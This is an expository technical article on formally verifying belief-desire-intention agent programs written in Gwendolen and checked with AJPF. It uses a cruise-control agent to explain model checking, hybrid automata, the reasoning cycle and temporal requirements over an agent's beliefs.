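# Formal verification of belief-desire-intention agent programs that control physical systems

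## Agents, controllers and model checking: the background

A car with adaptive cruise control must decide whether to speed up, hold its speed or brake, given the traffic ahead and what the driver is doing. It must also continually work out how far to open the throttle to reach the chosen speed, even uphill or with a full load. In many robots, satellites and unmanned aircraft, engineers split these jobs between a small *agent program*, which makes the high-level decisions, and a *controller*, which turns measurements into continuous commands for motors, brakes or thrusters. Formally verifying an agent program means proving mathematically that it meets its requirements in every situation it could face.

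In a belief-desire-intention (BDI) program, an agent acts on what it believes, what it wants and what it has committed to do. Much of the work on checking these programs comes from the computer scientists Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher and their collaborators, who use the BDI language Gwendolen and the model checker AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder).

*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) describes a typical example, a cruise-control agent. Its one goal is to drive at the speed limit, and it uses four yes-or-no facts: whether the gap to the car in front is safe, whether the car is at the speed limit, whether the driver is accelerating and whether the driver is braking. If the gap is safe and the driver is touching neither pedal, the agent commands acceleration, waits, and checks again. If the gap becomes unsafe, it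 commands braking unless the driver is already braking. The driver can override the agent, but even then it will not accelerate into an unsafe gap. The agent program contains no throttle angles or equations of motion, and it ran only with a simple Java simulation of the vehicles' motion, not in a real car.

### Feedback control

Those belong to the controller, whose method is older and simpler. Bernhardsson (2020), in *Introduction to Control*, gives the idea of feedback in a line: compare the actual result with the desired one and act on the difference. The alternative, open-loop control, is to make a plan and carry it out without looking. Cruise control of the plain kind, which according to Caltech's *Cruise control* page first went on sale in 1958 as an option on the Chrysler Imperial, senses the car's speed, compares it with the target and corrects. A common rule for the correction is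 "proportional plus integral":

u = k_p · (v_target − v) + k_i · ∫ (v_target − v) dt

Here u is the throttle opening, from 0 to 1, and v is the speed. The first term opens the throttle further as the car falls further below its target speed. Alone, it would leave the car a little slow on a hill, because the throttle would stay open only while some error remained. The second term adds up past error and keeps growing until the error is gone.

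In *Cruise control*, Murray and Åström (2019) simulated a 1,600 kg car travelling at 20 metres per second and reaching a 4-degree uphill slope, with a proportional gain (k_p) of 0.5 and an integral gain (k_i) of 0.1. The throttle rose from 0.17 to almost full, the speed error stayed under 1 metre per second, and the car was back at its target speed after 20 seconds. On a 6-degree slope, the throttle reaches its limit and the accumulated error needs special handling.

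This involves no choice between courses of action. Dennis and Fisher, in *Verifiable Autonomous Systems*, use a legged robot to distinguish adaptive systems from autonomous ones. A robot that takes shorter steps on ice and lifts its legs higher on sand is adaptive. They would call it autonomous only if it could also leave its path to examine something of interest, and they concede that the distinction is often hard to draw. The deciding part of a system and the control part also differ in a way that matters for proofs. Fisher and Dennis explain in their tutorial slides, *Verifiable Autonomy*, that the deciding part typically chooses among finitely many options, while the control part reacts predictably to surroundings that can vary without end.

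### Beliefs, desires and intentions

The BDI model began as philosophy. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) argued against one common account, which reduced intention to certain desires and beliefs. A person can rationally want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today, knowing that both cannot happen, but cannot rationally intend both. Intentions have to be consistent with each other and with the person's beliefs because people use them to coordinate action over time. Bratman (1987) went on to treat intentions as elements of partial plans, in which people settle on an end and decide on the means later.

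Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, turned the account into a design for a machine that has limited time to deliberate. The world changes while an agent deliberates, and the changes may invalidate the assumptions it is reasoning from. Existing plans reduce the amount of deliberation needed. Someone who has decided to go to a meeting only has to work out how to get there, and can ignore options that would make them miss it. In the design, a filter discards options that conflict with current plans before the agent weighs them, and an override lets some of them back in when the matter is important enough. The override is hard to set because an agent that reconsiders at every surprise gets no benefit from having plans, while one that rarely reconsiders will miss important changes.

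Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff, at the Australian Artificial Intelligence Institute, developed the computational version. In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI Architecture* (1991), they gave intention the same status as belief in a logic of branching possible futures. In *BDI Agents* (1995), they argued for beliefs, desires and intentions on engineering grounds, using air traffic management as the example. The system's beliefs include an estimate of the wind, which it has to store and update because readings come from only some aircraft at some times. Its desires are its objectives, which it may not be able to meet all at once.

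The case for intentions is less obvious. Recomputing the best landing sequence whenever the wind shifts takes too long, but never recomputing it means sometimes following a sequence that no longer works. Rao and Georgeff proposed that an agent store its chosen course of action and reconsider it only under set conditions. Their OASIS system was then undergoing trials at Sydney airport with live radar data. Its sequencing agent kept to a schedule until it believed either that all the aircraft had landed or that the next one could no longer make its assigned time.

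A BDI program of this sort runs in a loop. It reads new events, lists the options they open, picks some, adds them to its intentions, carries out a step, takes in further events, and drops goals that it has achieved or can no longer achieve. The options come from *plans* that the programmer writes in advance, each with a triggering event, a condition and a list of steps. The program does not need to reason in the full logic of belief and desire, which would be far too slow. Rao (1996) observed that working systems had tended to keep beliefs, desires and intentions as data structures instead. "The agent believes the gap is safe" therefore means that its store of facts contains an entry to that effect, or entries that imply it.

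That plainness helps anyone who has to check a decision. Suppose the car accelerates into a gap that is too short. If the entry "safe" was in the store, the plans worked correctly and the fault lies in the sensing or in the calculation of the gap. If it was missing, the plans are wrong. A single block of numerical code that maps sensor readings to throttle settings has no such entry to inspect. A requirement can also refer to the entry directly, for example by stating that the car must never accelerate without "safe" in the store. Dennis and Fisher remark that engineers used to be concerned with what a system does and when, and that autonomy adds the question of why it chose to. Dennis and colleagues also consider accident reports, for which an investigator will want to know what information the system had and what it was trying to achieve.

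### Testing, model checking and proof

Verifying a system means checking it against its stated requirements. Dennis and Fisher use the term "validation" for the separate task of checking whether those requirements were the right ones, which cannot be done by proof.

Most verification is testing. Fisher and Dennis explain the alternative, exhaustive checking, with a toy program that picks a number x from 1, 2, 3 and 4 at random and moves it one step at a time towards 2. The requirement is that x eventually equals 2. Someone who runs the program ten times has about a one-in-eighteen chance of never drawing a 4, and so of missing a mistake that occurs only in that case. An exhaustive check follows every possible run. This program has four (2; 1, 2; 3, 2; and 4, 3, 2), and all of them reach 2.

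*Model checking* automates this for systems too large to follow by hand. The tool negates the requirement, giving "x never equals 2", and searches for a run that satisfies the negation. It represents the system's possible runs by one finite automaton and the forbidden runs by another, and explores the two in step. The requirement holds if no run belongs to both. Otherwise, the tool reports a shared run as a counterexample, which shows the programmer how the system violated the requirement. Both are Büchi automata, which accept infinite sequences, because control software is not supposed to stop. A finite graph can represent an endless run if the run loops.

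In *deductive proof*, the verifier describes the system by a logical formula S and uses rules of inference to prove that S implies the requirement R. Since this does not enumerate states, a single proof can cover every possible speed or any number of cars. It usually requires an expert and a good deal of time. Model checking needs much less human guidance once the model and the requirement exist, but the number of distinct states must be finite, and it can still be enormous.

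Ordinary model checking examines a separately written model of the software, so it misses any error in the code that the model does not share. *Program model checking* instead explores the runs of the executable program itself. Java PathFinder does this for Java programs, using a modified virtual machine that records each choice it makes and can go back to try the others. AJPF extends it to agent programs. Checking the program directly is slower, and Fisher and Dennis reported that checks took minutes or hours in AJPF but seconds in Spin and NuSMV, which work on models.

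The requirement has to be in a form that a machine can check against a run of the program. The usual choice is linear temporal logic (LTL), which treats a run as a sequence of states, one per moment. A program satisfies an LTL formula if all its runs do.

| Formula | True of a run when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| always p (□p) | p holds in every state | Always, if the car is accelerating, the gap is safe. |
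| eventually p (◇p) | p holds in at least one state, now or later | The car eventually reaches the speed limit. |
| p until q | q holds in some state, and p holds in every state before it | The car stays in its lane until the next lane is clear. |
| p unless q | p until q is true, or p holds in every state for ever | The car holds its speed unless the driver brakes. |

Of the last two operators, only "until" requires its second condition to happen eventually. An "until" formula that waits for the next lane to clear is false on a motorway where it never does, however well the car behaves, whereas an "unless" formula can hold even if the driver never brakes. The operators can also be combined, and a typical requirement is "always, if the gap stops being safe, the car eventually brakes". A weakness of the logic is that "eventually" sets no deadline, so a car that brakes an hour later satisfies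 the formula.

### Hybrid automata, and why not to put the decisions in one

An engineer can put the agent and the controller into a single model instead of separating them. A *hybrid automaton* has a finite set of discrete modes, each with differential equations for how continuous quantities such as speed or temperature change. Henzinger (1996), in *The Theory of Hybrid Automata*, gives each mode an initial condition for starting there, a flow condition (the equations) and an invariant, which must hold for the system to stay in the mode. Each switch between modes has a jump condition.

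The course notes *Hybrid automata* model a thermostat with two modes, one with the heater on and one with it off. The heater may switch on once the temperature is at 17 degrees or below, and off once it is at 19 or above. Even this small model does not fully determine the thermostat's behaviour, because a mode's invariant can still hold after the switch becomes available, so the heater may come on at 17 degrees or somewhat later. Real machines are harder to model, and *Survey of modeling, analysis and control of hybrid systems* cautions that defining the switching and reset rules "can be really involved".

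To check such a model, a tool starts with the values the system can have when it enters a mode and computes a region containing every value it could reach in that mode. It then finds which of these values allow a switch and uses them as the starting values for the next mode. In 2013, Dennis and colleagues gave four arguments that this procedure is poorly suited to complicated decision-making.

One objection follows from the procedure. The region for a mode depends on its entry values, which depend on the mode before it. So an engineer cannot in general check the braking modes alone and leave the rest for later, and a change to one decision rule can mean checking the whole system again. A tool called PHAVer weakens this objection because it can check the physical system joined to a simplified stand-in for its software, and then the software joined to a simplified stand-in for the physical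 system. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their own approach is substantially similar.

They also pointed to the restricted mathematics. A problem is *decidable* if some algorithm always stops with the right answer, and many problems about hybrid automata are not. A timed automaton's only continuous quantities are clocks that all run at the same rate. Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998) proved in *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* that if one adds a single stopwatch, a clock that can pause, no algorithm can decide in general whether the automaton will reach a given state. Tools such as HyTech work on *linear* hybrid automata, where every condition must be a finite conjunction of linear inequalities and the rates of change may not depend on the quantities themselves. A room that cools faster when it is warmer breaks the second rule. A decision rule with an "or" breaks the first,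 so the modeller has to spread it over several transitions where one would be natural. Dennis and colleagues count the linear class as decidable, which seems too generous, because the class permits a stopwatch's rates of one and zero, and so a tool may fail to stop even there.

Their third complaint was that spreading logic over transitions multiplies the modes. A second version of the cruise-control agent, which can change lanes, receives seven yes-or-no facts, giving 128 combinations. A hybrid automaton may need many of these as separate modes with identical physics, and the tool may then split each mode again for every region of values it has to track. Checking the agent alone still leaves the 128 combinations, but it doesn't require computing trajectories for each one. Dennis and colleagues admit that their method also scales poorly as sensors and sensor values multiply.

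Their remaining reason is that a hybrid automaton describes the software and its physical surroundings together, which makes it a poor programming language for the software. The tool therefore checks a model of the implemented system, but certification often calls for evidence about the system itself. Researchers had built compilers that translate a few languages into hybrid automata, but none for agent programs. Modellers who found the decisions too cumbersome to write out often replaced them with a free choice among all the possible outcomes, so the tool could report failures that the real decision software would have prevented.

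These criticisms apply to some tools more than others. The points about linear conditions and exploding modes apply to HyTech and PHAVer. They apply less to KeYmaera, André Platzer's deductive prover, which works on small programs containing differential equations and accepts much richer conditions. The main complaints about KeYmaera were that proofs took time and skilled users, and that its low-level language made complex decisions awkward to express.

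Agent checking leaves out the motion. A proof that the agent accelerates only when it believes "safe" would also hold for a car with no brakes. Hybrid methods handle the speeds, braking force and reaction time that determine whether a gap is long enough to stop in. In 2011, Sarah Loos, Platzer and Ligia Nistor used KeYmaera to establish a formula for the safe gap and to prove that cars which respect it do not collide, first for two cars in one lane and eventually for any number of cars and lanes. Their model has no goal of reaching the speed limit and no highway code; when the gap is safe, the following car may choose any acceleration it is capable of. Dennis and colleagues took the formula as given and assumed that the software calculates it correctly. They then checked that their single-lane agent, which has the goal of reaching the speed limit, never accelerates unless it believes the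 gap is safe. They also checked that the lane-changing version, which follows the UK highway code on overtaking, never changes lane unless it believes that doing so is safe.

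## How a Gwendolen program makes decisions

The program below is a plain version of the single-lane cruise-control agent that Dennis and colleagues published in 2013. The logic is the same, except that they wrote theirs in EASS, a variant of Gwendolen for physical systems, which wraps each command in a request to an abstraction engine.

```
GWENDOLEN
:name: car

:Initial Beliefs:

:Reasoning Rules:
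can_accelerate :- safe, ~driver_accelerates, ~driver_brakes;

:Initial Goals:
at_speed_limit [achieve]

:Plans:
/* pursuing the goal */
+!at_speed_limit [achieve] : {B can_accelerate} <- accelerate, wait;
+!at_speed_limit [achieve] : {~B can_accelerate} <- *can_accelerate;

/* reaching the speed limit, or dropping below it */
+at_speed_limit : {B at_speed_limit, B can_accelerate} <- maintain_speed;
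-at_speed_limit : {~B at_speed_limit, ~G at_speed_limit [achieve]}
      <- +!at_speed_limit [achieve];

/* losing the safe gap */
-safe : {~B safe, ~B driver_brakes} <- brake;

/* the driver's pedals */
+driver_brakes : {B driver_brakes} <- brake;
+driver_accelerates : {B driver_accelerates, B safe, ~B driver_brakes}
      <- accelerate;
```

The list of initial beliefs is empty because all four basic facts come from sensors. The reasoning rule uses the notation of the logic programming language Prolog, in which `:-` means "if", a comma means "and" and `~` means "not". The agent works out `can_accelerate` whenever a plan needs it, and never stores it as a fact.

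A Gwendolen plan has the form *trigger : {guard} <- body*. The guard is the plan's condition, which can refer to beliefs (`B`) and goals (`G`), and the body contains the plan's steps, which Gwendolen's documentation calls deeds. In the first plan, when the agent takes on the goal of being at the speed limit, it accelerates and waits a while if it believes it can accelerate. Events and steps use the same signs.

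| Notation | As a trigger | As a step |
|---|---|---|
| `+safe` | The agent has just come to believe "safe" | Add the belief |
| `-safe` | The agent has just stopped believing "safe" | Remove the belief |
| `+!g [achieve]` | The agent has just taken on the goal g | Take on the goal |
| `-!g [achieve]` | Not available | Drop the goal |

Guards can compare two numbers but cannot do arithmetic, so a programmer could not calculate a stopping distance in one. They can also contain variables, although the car's guards do not need them. *The MCAPL Framework Manual 2024* (Dennis, 2024) shows how variables work with the example of a rescue robot. The robot looks for a square (X, Y) that may contain rubble and that it has not yet found to be empty. Gwendolen checks the stored beliefs one by one and selects square (1, 1). Once the robot has recorded that (1, 1) is empty, the same guard gives (3, 3).

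### Missing beliefs

`~B safe` means that "safe" is not among the agent's beliefs and does not follow from them. It does not mean that the agent believes the gap is unsafe. The *closed-world assumption* is that a statement is false if it cannot be established. The first version of the language had a separate symbol for "believes not", but the cruise-control agent relies only on the absence of a belief.

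The way a programmer names percepts therefore affects safety. If the gap sensor fails and reports nothing, the agent no longer believes "safe" and the car brakes. If the programmer had used a percept called "unsafe" instead, the agent could still accelerate after the sensor failed. The brake pedal has this weakness, because the agent takes a missing `driver_brakes` to mean that the driver is not braking.

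### Goals, waiting and intentions

Gwendolen has two types of goal. With an *achieve* goal, the agent carries out a plan and then checks whether it believes the goal to be true. If it doesn't, it looks for a plan again. With a *perform* goal, the agent carries out a plan once and drops the goal without this check. Reaching the speed limit has to be an achieve goal, because one burst of acceleration may not be enough.

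The step `*can_accelerate` suspends the agent's work on this goal until the agent believes `can_accelerate`. Meanwhile, the agent can respond to other events, which is useful when physical actions take time. The formal rule for adding a belief wakes any intention that is waiting for that belief. That rule alone would not be enough for the car, because `can_accelerate` can also become true when the agent loses a belief, as when the driver releases the brake. But according to Dennis, many other rules, including those for perception, wake every suspended intention so that the agent can test its condition again.

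The agent keeps its unfinished business in intentions. An intention is a stack of rows, each pairing a step with the event that led to it. Just after the agent has chosen to accelerate, the intention for its goal looks like this:

| Event | Step |
|---|---|
| `+!at_speed_limit` | `accelerate` |
| `+!at_speed_limit` | `wait` |
| `start` | `+!at_speed_limit` |

The agent works through the rows from top to bottom. "Start" marks an intention that no particular event triggered, such as one for an initial goal. The bottom row stays until the agent believes it is at the speed limit, which lets the agent attempt an achieve goal repeatedly.

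### The reasoning cycle

A Gwendolen agent runs through six stages, A to F, over and over.

In stage A, the program selects an intention. It takes its intentions in turn, skipping suspended ones, but if the current intention is locked, it must continue with that one. If every intention is suspended, it goes straight to perception and may then sleep until something changes.

In stage B, the agent finds the applicable plans, those whose trigger matches the event at the top of the intention and whose guard holds. If the intention already has steps to carry out, the agent needs no new plan and continues with those steps. In stage C, it picks one plan, by default the first in the program, and puts that plan's steps on top of the intention. In stage D, it executes only the top step.

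In stage E, the agent gets current percepts and new messages from its environment. It compares the percepts with its beliefs and, for each difference, creates an intention to add or remove a belief. Stage F turns each message into an event. Gwendolen attaches no built-in meaning to messages, so a program needs a plan even to believe what another agent tells it. Without such a plan, the message's content may be lost.

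A plan's guard therefore counts only at the moment of planning. The agent does not test it again before the second or third step.

### Three of the formal rules

The manual defines every stage by transition rules, which Dennis first set out in 2017. Each rule lists the conditions for using it above a line and the states before and after below the line. The versions here leave out the messages that arrive during perception and the values of variables, since the car's program has no variables.

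The perception rule is:

```
P = percepts(ξ)      L = { b ∈ B \ P : source(b) = percept }
──────────────────────────────────────────────────────────────
⟨ξ, ⟨… I, B …⟩⟩  →  ⟨ξ′, ⟨… I ∪ { new(start, +b) : b ∈ P \ B }
                            ∪ { new(start, −b) : b ∈ L }, B …⟩⟩
```

Here ξ is the environment before the agent queries it and ξ′ the environment afterwards. I is the set of waiting intentions, B the set of beliefs and P the set of current percepts. The dots stand for parts of the agent that the rule does not change. B \ P means everything in B that is not in P, and ∪ joins two sets. L contains the lost percepts, which are beliefs that came from perception and that the sensors no longer support. It excludes beliefs the agent records itself, such as the robot's note that a square is empty, because these should survive when the robot moves away. new(e, d) creates an intention with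 event e and step d. B is the same on both sides, so perception alone does not change what the agent believes.

That happens when the agent executes the step it has just created. This is the rule for removing a belief:

```
top(i) = −b      B₁ = { b′ ∈ B : b′ matches b }
──────────────────────────────────────────────────────────────
⟨ξ, ⟨… i, I, B …⟩⟩  →  ⟨ξ, ⟨… rest(i), I ∪ { new(−b, ε) }, B \ B₁ …⟩⟩
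```

The current intention is i, top(i) is its top step, and rest(i) is what remains without the top row. B₁ is the set of beliefs to delete. The symbol ε means "no plan yet". The agent has noted that it lost the belief and will look for a plan in a later cycle.

The third rule is for taking on an achieve goal g:

```
top(i) = +!g [achieve]      B, R ⊭ g
──────────────────────────────────────────────────────────────
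⟨ξ, ⟨… i … B, R …⟩⟩  →  ⟨ξ, ⟨… (+!g, ε) ; i … B, R …⟩⟩
```

R is the set of reasoning rules, and B, R ⊭ g means that g does not follow from the beliefs and the rules. The semicolon puts a new row on top of i. The old top row stays in place, so the agent will come back to it after trying a plan. If g does follow, a companion rule applies, and the agent deletes the row and moves on.

### The car loses its safe gap and regains it

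Suppose the car is below the speed limit, the driver is touching neither pedal, and the agent believes "safe" and has just taken on its goal. The gap closes during cycle 2 and opens again after cycle 6. The order of the intentions follows a logged run of the rescue robot in the manual, in which the agent handles a new percept first and otherwise takes its intentions in turn. The middle columns give the position at the end of each cycle.

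| Cycle | Sensors report "safe" | Agent believes "safe" | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | Finds that `can_accelerate` holds and commands `accelerate` |
| 2 | no | yes | Executes `wait`, then perceives the loss and creates an intention to remove the belief |
| 3 | no | no | Removes the belief, which creates an intention for the event `-safe` |
| 4 | no | no | Returns to its goal, finds it is not at the speed limit and takes on the goal again |
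| 5 | no | no | Handles `-safe` and commands `brake` |
| 6 | no | no | Finds that `can_accelerate` fails, suspends the goal's intention and sleeps |
| 7 | yes | no | Wakes, perceives "safe" and creates an intention to add the belief |
| 8 | yes | yes | Adds the belief, which creates an intention for `+safe` |
| 9 | yes | yes | Finds that `can_accelerate` holds, so the wait is over |
| 10 | yes | yes | Finds no plan for `+safe` and discards the event |
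| 11 | yes | yes | Finds it is still not at the speed limit and takes on the goal again |
| 12 | yes | yes | Commands `accelerate` |

The agent brakes three cycles after its sensors stop detecting a safe gap, and it uses one of those cycles to work on its goal. At the end of cycle 2, its belief that the gap is safe is out of date. An application can install a different selection order, which could let an agent accelerate based on such an outdated belief. This would still satisfy the requirement that the car accelerates only when the agent believes the gap is safe. The EASS variant shortens the delay by adding percepts directly to the agent's beliefs.

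The trace also shows why the guard for `-safe` includes the seemingly redundant check `~B safe`. One or more cycles can pass between the agent losing the belief and planning a response, and the gap may be safe again by then.

### What makes such a program checkable

A model checker must compute every state that can follow a given state. Gwendolen's rules define those states, and the language has no built-in random choice. Two runs of the car's program can therefore differ only if they receive different percepts or messages or, when there are several agents, if the agents act in a different order.

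The checker can also read the agent's stored beliefs, goals and intentions. When a requirement mentions the belief "safe", the checker can apply the same test that the agent applies to a guard. *Gwendolen*, the 2008 paper by Dennis and Farwer that introduced the language, describes some features added purely to help with this. For example, when an agent takes on a perform goal, it leaves behind a dummy step. Without that step, the record of the event that led to the goal could disappear, and a checker could no longer determine what the agent was pursuing.

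An action in a Gwendolen program, such as `accelerate`, is a call to code outside the agent, which carries out the action and reports success or failure. A checker can therefore replace that code with a simple stand-in without changing the agent program.

If an action fails while the agent is pursuing a goal, the agent registers a problem with the goal, and a plan can respond to that problem. If the action belongs to a plan triggered by a change of belief, then under the 2024 rules the agent deletes the step and carries on. The car's braking plan is of this kind, so the agent keeps no record of a failed `brake` command. Under the 2008 rules, the step would have stayed on the intention for the agent to try again.

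### Where programs go wrong

The effect of a missing plan depends on the event. If the agent has no applicable plan for a goal, it prints a warning and keeps looking for one, possibly forever. Removing the car's second plan would have this effect whenever the gap was unsafe. If the agent has no plan for a change of belief, it silently discards the event, as in cycle 10. That is usually what the programmer wants, because most changes need no response. But if someone deleted the plan for `-safe`, the agent would no longer brake for a closing gap and would give no warning. It would still never accelerate without believing "safe", so a check of that requirement alone would pass.

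The published program seems to have a subtler omission of this kind. Suppose the driver is pressing the accelerator when the car reaches the speed limit. `can_accelerate` is then false, so the plan that commands `maintain_speed` does not apply and the agent discards the event. No plan responds when the driver lets go. The agent's last command was to accelerate, and it sends no new one until the car drops below the limit, the gap becomes unsafe or the driver touches a pedal again. The car may therefore exceed the limit, depending on how long the controller keeps executing the old command.

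The order of steps in a plan also matters. If the first plan's body were `wait, accelerate`, the agent would test the guard, wait, and then accelerate without testing again. If it lost the belief "safe" in between, it would still accelerate, which would violate the requirement. Dennis and Farwer found a small ordering error with their checker. Their agent picked up a block by adding the belief that it had done so and then removing the belief that its hands were empty. It briefly held both beliefs, so the checker rejected the claim that this never happens.

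Another common error is to assume that the agent has already processed its latest percepts. Dennis describes a robot that had searched every square and had just lifted a piece of rubble. It had perceived the rubble in its hands but had not yet added the belief that it was holding it. None of its plans covered having searched every square without that belief, so it looped forever. Adding a step that did nothing fixed this by giving the robot time to add the belief. Waiting explicitly for the belief is tidier because it does not depend on counting cycles.

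A Gwendolen agent can also interleave its intentions, taking one step from each in turn, and this can make plans that are sensible alone interfere with each other. Another of the manual's robots has a plan to switch on its warning lights, lift any rubble it finds, switch off the lights, carry the rubble to square (2, 2) and drop it. A second plan sends the robot to the safe square (0, 0) when an alarm sounds. When the alarm sounded just as the robot found rubble at (0, 2), the robot switched on its lights, drove to (0, 0) and only then tried to lift the rubble.

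A *lock* solves this problem. After an intention reaches the step `+.lock`, the agent works only on that intention until it reaches `-.lock`. If the first steps are locked together, the robot lifts the rubble before it responds to the alarm. Everything else has to wait, including an alarm that should have been handled first. Dennis and colleagues used locks to keep sequences of steps together in the lane-changing version of the cruise-control agent. A long locked sequence in a car would delay the response to `-safe`, so a programmer should lock as few steps as possible.

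### From test language to working tool

Dennis and Farwer created Gwendolen to test the Agent Infrastructure Layer (AIL) and to supply default rules for it. They wrote that Gwendolen was "not intended for use as an actual programming language", and their example agents picked up blocks. Dennis, Farwer and colleagues had designed AIL as a common basis for many agent languages, because researchers had found it slow to build notions such as belief and goal into a model checker separately for each language. They first planned AIL as an intermediate language with its own reasoning cycle, but this proved too rigid for the existing languages, so they made it a toolkit of Java classes instead.

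A project on autonomous space software produced the EASS variant of Gwendolen, and by 2013 Dennis and colleagues had run agents written in EASS on several satellites in a hardware test facility. The *Journal of Open Source Software* published the whole framework in 2018, with Dennis as sole author. Dennis and Fisher dedicated their 2023 book to Gwendolen Sellers, "The original, you might say", so the language is presumably named after her.

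Gwendolen appears to have few users. BDI languages in general were not widely used when it appeared. *Challenges and Directions for Engineering Multi-agent Systems* (2012) reports a 2008 survey of 25 agent projects, of which ten used no agent platform and perhaps only two used one built around notions such as belief and goal. For Gwendolen itself, the evidence is indirect. In its repository, the MCAPL Project asks people to email bug reports to Louise Dennis. The 2024 release runs only on Java 8, which dates from 2014, because the version of Java PathFinder packaged with it does not work with later versions.

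*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) proposes using a BDI agent for a robot's high-level decisions because such agents can be verified, and gives Gwendolen as the example. AJPF checks the program before the robot runs, so the checking does not slow the robot down.

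## Stating requirements over beliefs, goals and actions

A Gwendolen agent keeps its beliefs, goals and intentions as data, so a requirement can refer to them directly. AJPF reads requirements from a property file, in a language that extends linear temporal logic with operators for what an agent believes, wants, intends and does. *Model checking agent programming languages* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2011) sets out the language in full, and Dennis's 2024 manual gives the current version.

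### The grammar and the operators

A property file follows this grammar:

```
basic    ::=  B(ag, f) | G(ag, f) | I(ag, f) | ItD(ag, f) | D(ag, f) | P(f) | ~basic

property ::=  basic | property & property | property || property
           |  []property | <>property | property U property | property R property
```

Here `ag` is the name of an agent, and `f` is a simple statement such as `safe` or `human(5, 5)`. The symbols `~`, `&` and `||` mean "not", "and" and "or", `[]` means "always", `<>` means "eventually", and `U` and `R` mean "until" and "release". `p -> q` ("if p, then q") is shorthand for `~p || q`.

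| Operator | True when |
|---|---|
| `B(car, safe)` | "safe" is among the car agent's beliefs or follows from them by its reasoning rules |
| `G(car, at_speed_limit)` | this is one of the agent's current goals |
| `I(car, at_speed_limit)` | this is a current goal and the agent has selected a plan for it |
| `ItD(car, brake)` | the action `brake` is a step in one of the agent's intentions |
| `D(car, brake)` | the last action to change the environment was this agent's `brake` |
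| `P(safe)` | "safe" is among the environment's current percepts |

Some of these tests are cruder than the words "intend" and "do" suggest. A car stuck behind a lorry still counts as intending to reach the speed limit, even though its intention is suspended until it can accelerate, because it has selected a plan. `D(car, brake)` stays true after the agent has braked until it takes another action. `P` refers to percepts in the program that stands in for the world during checking, so it doesn't test what is true in the real world.

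The grammar allows "not" only directly in front of an agent operator. This doesn't limit what the language can express, because a user can always push a negation inwards, for example by rewriting "not always p" as "eventually not p". The lack of quantifiers is more inconvenient. In 2013, Dennis and colleagues wanted to show that a search robot on a three-by-three grid would eventually believe it had visited every square if it never saw a human, and they had to list all nine squares in the formula.

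### Why this is not a full logic of belief

`B` applies only to simple statements, not to other formulas. A user therefore cannot require that a rubble-lifting robot believe that the medic believes there is a casualty at (5, 5). The programmer could store a fact called `medic_knows(human(5, 5))`, but the checker would process it as an ordinary label, unconnected to the medic's actual beliefs. In 2011, Dennis and colleagues deliberately left out nested beliefs and called their language relatively "shallow".

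Full logics of belief allow nesting. *Adaptation and Communication in Human-Robot Teaming to Handle Discrepancies in Agents' Beliefs* (2023) uses one in which "agent a believes" can precede any formula, including one about another agent's beliefs. The logic's models consist of possible worlds, which each agent ranks by plausibility. *A Complete Mental Temporal Logic for Intelligent Agents* (2025) combines belief with preference, intention and time. One of its axioms, which AJPF's grammar cannot express, is that an agent that prefers something believes that it prefers it.

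In a possible-worlds logic, an agent normally believes everything that follows from its beliefs. A Gwendolen agent believes only what it has stored and what its reasoning rules derive, and it can hold two contradictory beliefs, as the block-carrying agent in the previous section briefly did. This is a poor account of belief in general, but it suits verification because the checker has to examine the same beliefs that the agent's guards test. In 2013, Dennis and colleagues hoped to add operators for knowledge and for coalitions of agents, which the 2024 grammar lacks, and perhaps to extend some of the existing operators to a full logic.

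### Runs and temporal operators

AJPF generally checks a property only at the end of each reasoning cycle, so a belief that is added and removed within one cycle does not appear in the run. "Always", "eventually" and "until" have the meanings given earlier, starting from the state where the formula is evaluated. The formula *p R q* ("p releases q") holds at a state if q holds from then on, or if p holds at that state or a later one and q holds at every state up to and including that point, after which q no longer has to hold. "Eventually p" is short for *true U p*, and "always p" for *false R p*.

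The clauses for U and R in the 2011, 2013 and 2024 texts differ from these. The clause for U includes the words "in all runs", although a formula should be true or false of a single run. With those words, "not (p U q)" would mean that some run fails the condition, when it should mean that this run does. The clause for R swaps the two sides, so that p has to hold until q arrives. These look like slips, since all three texts also give the operators their standard semantics.

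### From outcomes to beliefs

A safety requirement is traditionally written as □¬bad, meaning that nothing bad ever happens. Checking this for a car would require a model of the road, the brakes and the other drivers. In 2013, Dennis and colleagues proposed checking □B¬bad instead, meaning that the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening. Similarly, "something good eventually happens" becomes "the agent eventually believes that something good has happened". The physical effects of the agent's choices then don't need to be modelled.

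They explain □B¬bad as "the agent never believes that something bad happens", but that describes a different requirement, □¬B bad. The two differ when the agent has no belief either way. An agent with no working sensors never believes that anything bad is happening, so it satisfies □¬B bad but fails □B¬bad from the start. AJPF cannot express □B¬bad as written, because "not" cannot go inside the belief operator. The programmer needs a positive fact that stands for "not bad", such as the cruise-control agent's `safe`.

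Dennis and colleagues want to establish that the agent never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe, which ties the belief to an action. "Always believes safe" is the wrong requirement for a car because it fails whenever another driver cuts in, which the agent cannot prevent. The requirement could instead be that the car accelerates only if it believes "safe", or only if it does not believe "unsafe". The first is better because it also guards against a dead sensor.

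An agent can satisfy every one of these formulas about belief and still cause a crash. If a fault makes the gap sensor read "safe" when the car in front is two metres away, the agent believes the reading, accelerates and crashes. *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2023) makes the general point that agents form beliefs from partial observations, and that the possibilities they consider might not include the real one.

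Dennis and colleagues write that their guarantees are about the system's decisions and "not about its external effects". They argue that any guarantee about effects depends on assumptions about how the world behaves, and that a detailed model of the world hides those assumptions in code, where users and even the modellers may overlook them. They prefer to prove properties of the agent alone and then add an explicit assumption, for example that the agent believes "safe" only when the gap really is long enough. They also want to know whether the agent would make the same decision as a human operator given the same information, since a human driver with the same faulty instrument might crash too.

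This is a good answer when the fault lies in the sensor, since someone has to check the sensor anyway. It is less convincing when the agent program itself causes the false belief, for example by failing to drop "safe" after the percept has gone. A requirement that mentions only beliefs would miss that mistake. The percept operator can catch some such cases:

```
[]<> (P(safe) || ~B(car, safe))
```

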